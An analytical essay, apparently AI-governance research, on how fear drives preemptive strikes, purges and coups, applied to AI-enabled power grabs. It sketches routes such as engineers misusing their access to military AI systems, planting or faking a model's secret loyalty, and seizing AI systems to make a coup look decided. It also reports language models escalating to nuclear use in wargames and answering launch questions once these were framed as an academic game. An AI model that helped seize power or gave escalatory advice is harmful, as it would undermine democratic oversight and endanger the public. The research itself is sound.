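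In 1950 China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached its border with Korea. Betts thinks they almost certainly wouldn't have. If he is right, fear led China into more than two years of avoidable war with the United States. That fear also made an American attack on China more likely. After China entered the war, Stuart Symington, a senior American official, proposed an air and naval war against China itself, but President Truman rejected the idea.

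Betts considers only the Israeli attack of 1967 clearly right. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, Arab leaders were threatening war, and Israel was too narrow to absorb an invasion. Israel also couldn't wait long, because it had to call up its reservists to match the Arab armies, and keeping them away from their jobs could have ruined the economy.

Even so, Egypt may not have been about to attack. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded Israel's armed forces in 1967, said in 1968 that he didn't think Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had wanted war. Nasser had moved troops into Sinai after the Soviet Union wrongly told him that Israel was massing forces against Syria. On this reading, a false report frightened Egypt, Egypt's response frightened Israel, and the cost of staying mobilised limited how long Israel could wait before acting.

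A government could face a similar deadline with AI. Suppose it disconnected the army's AI systems because it suspected that their developer had tampered with them. If the army could function without them for only a few weeks, the government would then have to trust the developer again or move against it, even if the evidence was still unclear.

### Why the United States didn't use its atomic monopoly

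After 1945 the United States had about as strong a motive for preventive war as any state has had. It alone had atomic bombs, it increasingly saw the Soviet Union as an enemy, and its leaders knew the monopoly wouldn't last. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb sooner than American leaders had expected.

RAND's study describes how many prominent people wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it became a greater threat. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, said in 1946 that the only defence against the atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, suggested attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused to accept international control of atomic weapons. In June 1948 the Air War College concluded that military action before the Soviets had atomic weapons appeared to be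 the only way to make the United States secure. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten one to make Moscow accept international control.

Gentile, in an article on postwar American air planning, writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic in recommending it because Americans were so strongly opposed to striking first. Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, called such talk "worse than nonsense". Truman never adopted the idea, and in April 1950 he approved a policy paper that explicitly rejected it.

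The calls grew louder after the Korean War began that June, although the monopoly was already over. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly urged Americans to become the first "aggressor for peace", and Truman rebuked him. When General Orvil Anderson told a reporter that he was ready to launch an atomic attack on the Soviet Union, Truman had the Air Force remove him from his post. But Truman's own diary shows that he considered ending the Korean War by giving Stalin a nuclear ultimatum. President Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war several times before he ruled it out in January 1955.

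Historians of preventive war give a lot of weight to conscience. RAND's study finds that opponents of preventive war spoke more about their moral revulsion than about the enormous cost. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, also describes moral aversion as probably the most important reason for American restraint. But the military case for attacking was weak. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, which would have killed a great many people without stopping the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Since there were both moral and military reasons not to attack, we can't tell whether conscience would have been enough if victory had looked easy.

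It also mattered who could give the order. In September 1948, Truman approved a policy that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president alone. Generals who wanted a war could argue for one but couldn't lawfully start it.

This is probably the best evidence against the idea that a state with a temporary lead will always use it. Betts also thinks events showed that waiting was wise, since Stalin died within a few years and the Soviet Union never attacked. But one good outcome doesn't show how risky it was to wait. An attack with AI might also be far more tempting than an atomic one, because fewer of a government's officials would object on moral grounds if it could disable a rival's weapons overnight without killing anyone.

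Fear had also helped create the US nuclear monopoly, and in this case it led to a race much more easily than to a war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that the United States built the bomb in a race against a supposed German project. Germany never came close to having a bomb.

### Why rulers purge their partners

People planning a coup are harder to watch than an army on a border, and those who lose a power struggle may be killed. Rivals inside a government are therefore likely to be quicker than states to strike first.

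*The Enemy Within* (Roessler, 2011) asks why so many rulers in sub-Saharan Africa have excluded whole ethnic groups from government, even though this can lead to civil war. Roessler blames the commitment problem. In a country with weak institutions, a ruler often shares control of the army with powerful partners, some of whom helped him take power. Any of them could use their soldiers to seize full power, and nobody can credibly promise not to.

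To protect himself, the ruler puts relatives and trusted friends in key posts. As the research institute PRIO explains in a note on Roessler's later book, this threatens the other members of the coalition and gives them a reason to strike first. The ruler sees them becoming nervous, suspects a plot and throws them out of the government, often along with other members of their ethnic group. They can no longer stage a coup from inside, but they can start a rebellion.

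A ruler may accept this exchange even if he fully understands it. Suppose a partner who stays in government has a 10% chance each year of attempting a coup, and half of all attempts succeed. The ruler then has a 5% chance each year of losing power. If he expels the partner, the chance of a rebellion is 20%, but only one in ten reaches the capital, so his chance of losing power falls to 2%. He is therefore safer after the purge, even though it makes the country much more dangerous.

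Roessler tested the argument with data on which ethnic groups had a share of central power. He found that excluding a group made it less likely to attempt a coup and more likely to rebel. This fits his theory, but rulers may also have excluded the groups that were already most likely to rebel, which would make exclusion appear to cause more rebellion than it did. He extends the argument in his later book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (2016).

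A purge can end in the leader's overthrow, as it did in Chad. In 1989 President Hissène Habré accused his former army commander, Idriss Déby, of plotting against him. Déby fled to Sudan, raised a force and overthrew Habré the following year. Habré's accusation either created the threat he feared, if Déby had been loyal until then, or only delayed a plot that was already under way.

A purge isn't necessarily a seizure of power, since the ruler already holds office. But it comes close to a self-coup if it gives one person control of a government that several people had shared. Fear could similarly lead a president to purge everyone who shares control of an army's AI systems, and AI would make it easier for him to manage without the people he removed.

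### Congo in 1998

The most destructive purge of this kind grew out of an alliance. In 1996 and 1997, a coalition of African governments and liberation movements helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). According to Chemouni's *Book Review* (2018) of *Why Comrades Go to War*, a history by Roessler and Harry Verhoeven, the coalition saw itself as liberating the country. Rwanda's ruling party led the effort, and its allies included the ruling movements of Uganda, Eritrea and Ethiopia.

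Kabila became president, and a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, became chief of staff of the new Congolese army. Kabila therefore depended on soldiers who answered to another government. By 1998 trust was so low that guards were checking for weapons even at meetings of the Council of Ministers, according to an account posted by Afridesk. In July Kabila removed Kabarebe. At the end of the month, fifteen months after taking power, he ordered all foreign troops out of the country. African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics*, a report on a talk by the two scholars, describes the order as a hasty move meant to catch the Rwandans off guard.

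Within days, soldiers in eastern Congo rebelled with Rwanda's support, and Rwanda flew troops across the country to an airbase near the Atlantic coast. From there they advanced on the capital. Stejskal, in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, calls the plan a "second coup". It failed when Angola, which had helped bring Kabila to power, sent its army to save him. The war eventually drew in nine governments. Verhoeven and Roessler's research summary, *When Comrades Go to War*, puts the number of deaths in the two Congo wars at more than four million. Kabila stayed in power until 2001, when one of his bodyguards shot him.

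This may have been a self-fulfilling cycle, because the suddenness of Kabila's order suggests he was afraid of what the Rwandans would do with a warning. He had other reasons to expel them, since many Congolese resented having foreigners in charge of their army. But if he had only wanted to please the public, he could have given his allies notice.

It is harder to say what Rwanda would have done if Kabila had trusted it. Insurgents based in Congo were attacking Rwanda, and Rwanda's leaders might have replaced any Congolese president who failed to stop them. Or they might have been preparing to remove Kabila only because they saw him preparing to remove them. These explanations can all be partly true. The expulsion at least turned a coalition in crisis into an open war very quickly.

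A president could end up in Kabila's position if engineers from an AI company ran the systems that commanded the army. He would depend on them for his security and might come to see them as the greatest threat to it. If he decided to expel them, he would want to do it suddenly, because they could misuse their access until they lost it. If the engineers expected this, they would have a reason to act first. But the company would have no army of its own and no territory to retreat to, so it would be much less likely than Rwanda to be able to keep fighting after losing access.

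### Indonesia in 1965

On the night of 30 September 1965, soldiers in Jakarta kidnapped and killed six of Indonesia's most senior generals. Their leader was Lieutenant Colonel Untung, a commander in the presidential guard. In a radio broadcast the next morning, the group, called the 30 September Movement, said it had acted to stop a coup against President Sukarno. It alleged that a CIA-backed "Council of Generals" had planned to carry out the coup with troops assembling for Armed Forces Day on 5 October.

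The Movement had said it was preventing military rule, but it helped to bring about more than thirty years of it. It hadn't targeted Major General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve. He took charge of the army and defeated the uprising in Jakarta within about a day. The army then blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had millions of members, and organised or encouraged massacres of people it linked to the party. Most estimates of the death toll are about 500,000 or higher. Suharto took over Sukarno's powers in March 1966 and ruled until 1998.

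Historians disagree about who planned Indonesia's 30 September Movement of 1965, and why. The army always maintained that the Communist Party had planned the whole operation as a bid for power. Benedict Anderson and Ruth McVey of Cornell University argued in a 1966 analysis that it was mainly a revolt by discontented army officers. John Roosa's *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006) takes a position between these two. It argues that the party's chairman and a small secret bureau organised the Movement with sympathetic officers, while most party members knew nothing about it.

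They also disagree about the generals. Senior officers did meet to discuss politics, but they denied planning a coup, and nobody has found good evidence of one set for 5 October. Roosa thinks the army's leaders were instead waiting for an excuse to attack the Communist Party, such as a failed communist uprising. If so, the Movement was right that the generals were dangerous but wrong about what they would do next, and its attack gave the army the excuse it wanted.

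This may be the clearest historical case of a preemptive strike that produced what it was supposed to prevent. But it may not pass the test for a self-fulfilling cycle, because the army might have taken power anyway, though probably later and perhaps with fewer deaths. Sukarno's health was poor, and the army and the communists both expected a struggle over who would succeed him.

The Movement also misjudged what a first strike could do. It removed the people it feared but left their organisation intact, so the survivors could unite against it around a widely shared grievance. Someone who arrested an AI company's executives on suspicion of a plot might make the same mistake, if staff who had never thought of seizing power still controlled the company's systems and concluded that they were next. An AI-enabled strike that disabled every army unit or datacentre at once would leave no such survivors,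 so Indonesia is a less reliable warning for someone who thinks he has such a weapon.

### Chile's Plan Z

General Augusto Pinochet and the other heads of Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, on 11 September 1973. Some weeks later, their government published a *White Book* in which it claimed that the coup had come just in time to stop "Plan Z", a supposed left-wing plot to murder senior officers during the September national holidays and set up a dictatorship.

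The timing alone makes this hard to believe as an explanation of the coup, because officers had been planning it for months and the new rulers presented the document only after they had won. Nobody has produced convincing evidence that Allende's government adopted such a plan. According to a 1975 US Senate report on covert action in Chile, two people who worked with the CIA had helped prepare the *White Book*.

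Some of the officers were probably afraid. Chile was deeply divided, both the left and the right had armed groups, and left-wing activists had contacts among the sailors. But the officers could have feared disorder without knowing of any specific plot, and many also wanted to end Allende's policies whether or not he threatened them.

Although the story didn't cause the coup, it made it easier for ordinary soldiers to treat prisoners brutally, because they heard that their opponents had meant to kill them and their commanders. Interrogators then demanded that prisoners reveal their part in the alleged plan. A pretext invented after a seizure of power can therefore create real fear and help the new rulers stay in control.

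An AI version of Plan Z would be easy to produce. A president who took over a leading company could publish a model that seemed to contain a secret loyalty to the company's chief executive. Few people could check whether the company had put it there or the government had added it later. Records with reliable dates, held outside both the company and the government, would be much better evidence, because the important question would be what the president's staff knew before they acted.

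### When soldiers expect a coup to succeed

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup can also succeed because soldiers expect it to. He studied 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, examined ten attempts in Ghana in detail, and interviewed people who took part in coups there.

Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is an assurance game among soldiers, in which each tries to do what the others will do. Most soldiers care about who should rule, but they care more about avoiding a civil war and not ending up on the losing side. The side that persuades them the result is already decided therefore tends to win, and it need not be the side with more firepower or popular support.

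Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 points to a soldier and being on the losing side is worth nothing. He loses 2 points if he supports a coup he dislikes, whoever wins, so he will join only if he thinks it has more than a 60% chance of success. A soldier who gains 2 points from supporting a coup he likes will join at anything above 40%. If a convincing broadcast raises everyone's estimate from 35% to 65%, both will switch from opposing the coup to supporting it, although neither has changed his mind about who should govern.

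In a coup, commanders at the top of an army have an advantage over junior officers because they can call meetings, issue orders and make their success look inevitable before anyone has organised resistance.

Even coup leaders who nominally control nearly all the force in a country can fail. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the interior ministry all supported a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. But they appeared nervous at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Soldiers could see that the outcome was in doubt, and the coup collapsed in three days.

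Expecting a coup to succeed and fearing a rival can reinforce each other. If officers think soldiers would follow whoever moved first, each has more to gain from moving and more to fear from waiting. A rumour that a general's coup would succeed could therefore frighten a president into acting, even if it included nothing new about what the general wanted.

AI could make a coup depend less, or more, on what soldiers expect each other to do. Machines that obey one commander don't need to guess what other machines will do, so a plotter who controlled enough of them wouldn't have to convince soldiers that others will join, the step at which many coups have failed. But while armies still depend on people, soldiers will watch which side the AI systems obey. A plotter who publicly took over a few of these systems, or faked a convincing video of doing so, might persuade everyone else that the coup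 had already succeeded.

### What the record leaves out

Historians see only some of the cases needed to judge whether fear usually leads people to strike first. RAND acknowledges that the examples in its study can't include covert attacks that have stayed secret. Sabotage and assassination are probably more common as first strikes than open war, so Reiter's count may miss the kind of preemption most likely in a struggle over AI.

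Even the coup cases we know about can mislead us about whether rulers' fears were justified, because a successful purge prevents the coup that would have confirmed the threat. Suppose 100 rulers each suspect a partner, and 40 of the partners are plotting. If all the rulers purge their partners and every purge works, nobody sees a coup. If none of them acts, 40 face a coup attempt. The danger is the same either way, but a historian who studied only rulers who purged would think the fear was baseless, and one who studied only rulers who waited would think rulers weren't afraid enough.

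The winners also control the archives. Suharto's government promoted its own version of 1965 for three decades, and people who might have known what the generals were planning were dead. And disasters attract more study than rivalries that faded quietly. Kabila's break with Rwanda is famous because of the war that followed. A president who wrongly suspected an ally but held off acting would hardly appear in the record.

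The last problem affects Roessler's work less because he compared groups that rulers excluded with groups they kept in government. But his results come from countries where leaders controlled soldiers personally and courts could do little to stop them. In a stable democracy today, a president who distrusts a general can usually dismiss him, and the general can usually retire in safety, so they have much less to fear from each other than Kabila and Kabarebe did.

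So Congo and Indonesia are a poor guide to how often a president and an AI company would fight under present conditions. They would be a better guide if AI gave each side the means to seize control and left neither protected from the other.

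## What experiments and crisis exercises show

Experimenters can put two people in a position to disable each other and record what both do. This lets them count the frightened people who hold back, whom historians rarely hear about.

### Will people strike first with nothing to gain?

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether people will attack merely because somebody could attack them. Simunovic's thesis on the experiment, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes two players who know nothing about each other and each see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both get the highest possible payoff. A player who presses it loses some of their payoff, while the other player loses more and can no longer press.

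Nobody can profit by attacking a peaceful opponent, so greed is no reason to press the button, but nearly half of the participants attacked. Some might have done it out of spite, so Simunovic and colleagues had other participants face an opponent who had no button and so posed no threat. Only one of those 26 attacked. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, still far below half. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested both motives again with 176 participants and also found that attacks came from fear rather than spite.

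Players didn't need to dislike each other to attack. When the experimenters divided players into arbitrary groups, the players attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. Arbitrary groups have no history of conflict, though, so real hostility might still make people quicker to attack.

Waiting is the better choice only if the opponent is likely to wait too, though Simunovic describes it as clearly better. Suppose each player starts with $15, an attack costs the attacker $1 and the victim $10, and if both decide to attack, each is equally likely to be first. Attacking is then worth more on average if the chance that the opponent attacks is above about 18%, the preemption threshold. If half of all opponents attack, waiting is worth $10 on average and attacking is worth $11.75. Hardly anyone attacked an opponent who couldn't hurt them, which suggests that players attacked out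 of fear. Their fear was justified, but only because so many others were afraid too, which made it self-fulfilling.

The other half of the players waited. Fear spread a long way in this experiment, but it didn't set off the full cascade described earlier, in which each group that decides to attack frightens the next until everyone attacks. The players who waited may have trusted strangers, or they may never have worked out how many others would be frightened.

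### Does it help to know the other player, or to make promises?

The red-button game is played once, whereas rivals in AI may face each other for years, with more at stake each year. Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a closer match in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't retaliate.

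Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, which supports the idea that mistaken beliefs about a rival's character can cause a first strike. They also found that mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility, which suggests that a long relationship doesn't have to become more dangerous with every round.

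These games are about fear of an attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the other main motive, fear of a rival's growing strength, in *Preventive Wars*. Their game has two stages, like Slantchev's example of the two countries and the disputed territory. In each stage, the rising power offers a division of the prize, and the declining power accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the rising power becomes more likely to win a fight.

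The results mostly fit the theory of the commitment problem. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. High fighting costs almost eliminated these wars in some conditions.

Wars were also less common when the players could talk. The theory gives little reason to expect this, because nobody can enforce a rising power's promises. People may keep promises, or believe them, more often than the theory assumes. Generals who expect machines to replace their army might therefore accept a president's sincere offer.

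Repeated interaction reduced preventive wars too. This finding is less reassuring for power grabs, because a ruler who used AI to take permanent control wouldn't have to face the losers again.

### Do people break democratic rules because they expect their opponents to?

In a democracy, a self-coup is easier if voters tolerate it. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and Adjodah, 2023) examines why people who say they value democracy vote for politicians who weaken it. One possible reason is that they expect the other side to break the rules first.

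In a survey of 1,973 people in the United States, partisans who thought their opponents were more willing to subvert democratic norms were also more willing to do so themselves. This is consistent with fear being the cause but doesn't show this on its own, because people who want to break the rules might excuse themselves by saying their opponents would too.

Braley and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. The partisans then became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. The experimenters had changed only what people believed about the other side, so at least part of the willingness to break rules came from those beliefs.

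Larger tests have since supported this. In a study of more than 32,000 Americans, Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 ways to reduce anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between parties. Correcting false beliefs about the other party was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. James Druckman and colleagues (2023) found that a similar correction also reduced support for such practices among American legislators, who are much closer to power than ordinary voters.

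In Voelkel's study, warning people that democracy could collapse reduced their support for undemocratic practices. This is some evidence that fear restrains people, and against 80,000 Hours' worry that warnings about power grabs could trigger a scramble for power. But fear of collapse gives voters a reason to protect the rules, while voters who fear that the other party will destroy democracy may think the rules have already stopped protecting anyone.

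Corrections like these work only when the truth is reassuring. They also describe the average member of a large group. A president who suspects the head of an AI company would learn little about her from a survey showing that most executives respect elections, and she might be lying about her own views.

The participants also risked nothing by giving up their suspicions, because each had only one vote among millions. A president could lose power if he wrongly trusted a plotter, so he would probably demand much stronger evidence before he relaxed.

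### How do officials respond to a rival's AI programme?

RAND has run exercises simulating crises over advanced AI, with players including policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Rich Girven, who works on the series, writes that his team ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. Each exercise lasts two hours, and the series took more than 1,400 player-hours, so sessions averaged about 13 players.

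The scenario closest to preemption is about a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions, with roughly 80 players in total if the sessions were of typical size. The players act as a committee of senior American officials advising the president. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

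What the players recommended depended on what they believed about the technology:

- Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Judgements about that advantage also affected how seriously players considered options that could make the relationship with China less stable.
- Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or act against China's.
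- Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in order to reach an understanding with China.

This fits the claim that believing in a first-mover advantage makes people more aggressive, but it doesn't show that the belief was the cause. Players who already favoured confronting China might have found it easy to believe that AGI would be decisive. The exercise is also mostly evidence about milder responses to fear, because players chose among ways to race, obstruct or negotiate, none of which is a seizure of power.

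One result bears on power grabs at home. Predd and colleagues note that the aggressive response would require bypassing the government's normal processes, which also make it hard for a president to seize power. Officials who bypassed them out of fear of China could make a self-coup easier without intending to. This resembles the 80,000 Hours scenario in which fear of a foreign rival leads to a takeover at home, except that here real people recommended the first step.

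The players also wanted the government to have a quick way to find out whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. In the scenario they had to judge China's timetable and the company's claim without one, so a company that exaggerated its progress could frighten officials into helping it.

The exercise simulates only American decisions, so it can't show how Chinese leaders would interpret them or whether their response would make the Americans more afraid. Another exercise, a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis, had a team for each side. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls that the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is a single anecdote, but the security dilemma predicts this kind of misreading, and it happened among people who had come to study crises.

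Neither exercise can give a probability. Girven says RAND's series is meant for preparedness, not prediction. A two-hour meeting can reveal an argument that officials find persuasive, such as the need to bypass slow procedures, but it can't show how often a real cabinet would act on it.

### What advice might leaders get from AI?

A frightened leader may also ask an AI system what to do. The best-known evidence on how it might answer comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

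On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's action, announced an intention and chose their own action. They chose at the same time, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The table shows how often each model crossed three lines. Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for battlefield use.

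| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

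The models rarely backed down under threat. After one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never made any, even when losing badly.

In one scenario, about fear of a first strike, the game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini ended in all-out nuclear war within five turns. When Claude played Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. The same scenario could therefore lead to nuclear war or restraint, depending on which models played, but one or two games per pairing are too few to show how often either would happen.

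Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. This looks like the preventive motive, but Payne gave deadlines only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The models also talked about closing windows of opportunity in every game about rising and declining powers, but at least one was repeating a warning in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

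The games don't show that fear alone is enough to make a rival seize power first. The models were fighting over territory, and every game ended with a winner, so they weren't in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back too. GPT-5.2's opponents attacked it more freely once they had learned that it was harmless, as a predatory rival would.

### Do the models or the games cause the escalation?

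League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They placed two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute in a military crisis and had AI players run them. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

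If goals explain the difference, ambition rather than fear caused the escalation. League and Dawson are cautious about this explanation because they ran each version only a few times. Their players also described their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a list, and this difference could matter as much as the goal.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the training data is a likely cause. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts may overestimate how aggressive leaders are. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games show how language models behave but reveal little about how people would behave in a crisis.

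The models' own behaviour matters, though, when people use them for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this behaviour more directly by asking eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these recommendations were to threaten nuclear use, not to carry it out. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

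The number of decisions per game explains part of the contrast with Payne's results. His games averaged about 31 decisions, and if each carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 45% of games. Consulting a model on every turn of a long crisis can therefore be dangerous even if the model rarely gives dangerous advice. But 45% is well short of Payne's 95%, so his scenarios, or the models' reactions to each other, must account for the rest of the difference.

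The wording of the question can change the advice:

- Three of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested recommended nuclear options more often when they read that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.
- In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a dispute over Greenland, all eight models became more aggressive when the scenario was framed around coercion.
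- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the choice of launching a nuclear strike on an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Some were far less likely to recommend it when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine answered when it was presented as a move in an academic game.

This sensitivity could create a self-fulfilling cycle. A president who fears a company will describe the situation in frightened terms, perhaps as a threat to the republic's survival. If the model then recommends harsher measures, the president may take its answer as independent confirmation of a fear that he put into the question.

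Asking the model again wouldn't solve this. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a leader could keep asking until he got the answer he wanted. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so even a consistent answer could be wrong. If a president and an executive relied on the same model, they could make the same mistake about each other at the same time.

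All of these tests used models that were no longer the most advanced by December 2026. Jensen and colleagues tested some newer models than Payne did, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their results can't show whether the latest models give better advice. None of the researchers asked a model whether to seize power at home.

### Would presidents and executives behave the same way?

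Larger stakes don't necessarily make a first strike less attractive, so laboratory games can be informative even though the participants are usually students who might lose only the price of a meal. If every payoff in the $15 game were a million times larger, the preemption threshold would still be about 18%, because it depends on the payoffs' relative sizes.

The bigger problem is that attacks in the red-button game always work. If 25% of attacks failed, and a failed attack cost the attacker $10, left the other player unharmed and ended the game, the threshold would rise from 18% to about 60%. If more than about 47% failed, even a player certain that the other was about to attack would do better to wait.

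The finding that nearly half of people strike first probably exaggerates the present danger, because plotters in a stable democracy today might fail, and the penalty would be much worse than the $10 loss in the experiment. But if AI made coups quick and reliable, real rivals would face a situation much more like that of the players with the red buttons.

Powerful people also differ from students. Many wanted power enough to spend decades pursuing it, so ruling alone may appeal to them more. But they also have more experience with rivals, and they usually have advisers and months to think. Druckman's result suggests that legislators respond to reassuring facts much as voters do, but it concerns attitudes expressed in a survey, and a legislator who disapproves of breaking the rules may still go along with a leader who breaks them.

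Role play has the opposite problem from laboratory games. The players may be real officials, but they face no consequences if they are wrong. League and Dawson think wargames, unlike real life, give players a strong bias toward action, and Panda and Reddie say that players, like governments in public, seem to overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A real president can also postpone a decision, ask for more intelligence or do nothing for weeks, but an exercise in which players did this would be dull.

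A better test would combine the two methods. Researchers could recruit officials and executives, have them play both sides of a domestic crisis over AI, and tell a random half of the groups that moving first would be decisive. If those groups tried to seize control more often, that belief would be the likely cause. The players should also be free to wait, talk or appeal to a court, since an exercise that offers only ways to attack can't show how often people would choose restraint.

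## What could stop the cycle

The right remedy for a power grab depends on why somebody would attempt one. If a president fears that an AI company is about to seize power, inspectors might reassure him by showing that it isn't. But a president who wants to rule alone would learn from the same inspection only that nobody is ready to stop him.

| Why someone might seize power | What could prevent it | What would help little |
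|---|---|---|
| They think a rival is about to act | Evidence about the rival's preparations, and protection for whoever loses | Threats, which confirm the fear |
| They expect to be at a rival's mercy later | Limits that will still bind the rival once it is stronger | Proof that the rival is friendly today |
| They want to rule alone | Obstacles that make an attempt likely to fail | Reassurance |
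| They think they would rule better than anyone else | Independent people who check their evidence and can act lawfully | More warnings about how bad their rivals are |

### Making it less dangerous to wait

People can risk waiting longer if losing is less ruinous, as the example of allies rescuing a coup's victims showed. In the first numerical example (W = 10, F = 8, B = 3, L = 0), increasing the loser's payoff, L, from 0 to 2 raises the preemption threshold from 40% to about 67%. Someone who saw a 50% chance of a rival's coup would then wait instead of striking first.

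Lowering the winner's payoff, F, from 8 to 6 raises the threshold only to 57%. But if seizing power alone is worth 9.5, the threshold starts at 14%. Taking 2 from the winner then raises it to 45%, while giving 2 to the loser raises it to 33%. So protecting losers isn't always the better choice. It matters most when people would gain little from their own coup and have a lot to fear from a rival's.

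Defeated politicians have less to fear if courts protect them, if regional governments keep their own police, or if another country will take them in. A 2026 RAND paper on resilience similarly suggests that countries that lose the initial sprint for advanced AI could still do well if they use it wisely. A promise of mercy from the likely winner is worth much less because the winner could break it, so protection has to come from someone the winner doesn't control.

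None of this works if ruling alone is better than sharing power. Suppose F is 11. A rival who is sure the other will wait gets 11 by seizing power and 10 by waiting, so reassurance encourages them to seize it. Raising L to 2 doesn't help either. If a lone attempt had a 20% chance of failing, and failure left the plotter with nothing, the attempt would be worth only 8.8. The threshold would be about 29%, and reassurance could start to work. Obstacles therefore have to come before reassurance when a rival is greedy. Tan's deposits and a guaranteed share of the prize are other ways to change these payoffs.

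### Why a sincere promise may not be believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the AI governance researchers L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask how the United States could convince a rival that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten the rival's survival. They model the problem as a game with four steps, shown here with illustrative numbers:

1. The US government is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which.
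2. The government makes a promise or accepts some other cost to show restraint.
3. The rival either starts a preventive war, which costs each side 20, or waits.
4. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive lead. If it uses the lead, the rival loses 100, an aggressive government gains 50 and a restrained one gains nothing. If it doesn't, both sides get 0.

Both kinds of government will make the promise, because both want to avoid the war, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind it faces. It can rely on the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 from domination. It would still gain 20 by breaking the promise if the penalty were 30, but it would lose 10 if the penalty were 60, so it would then keep its word.

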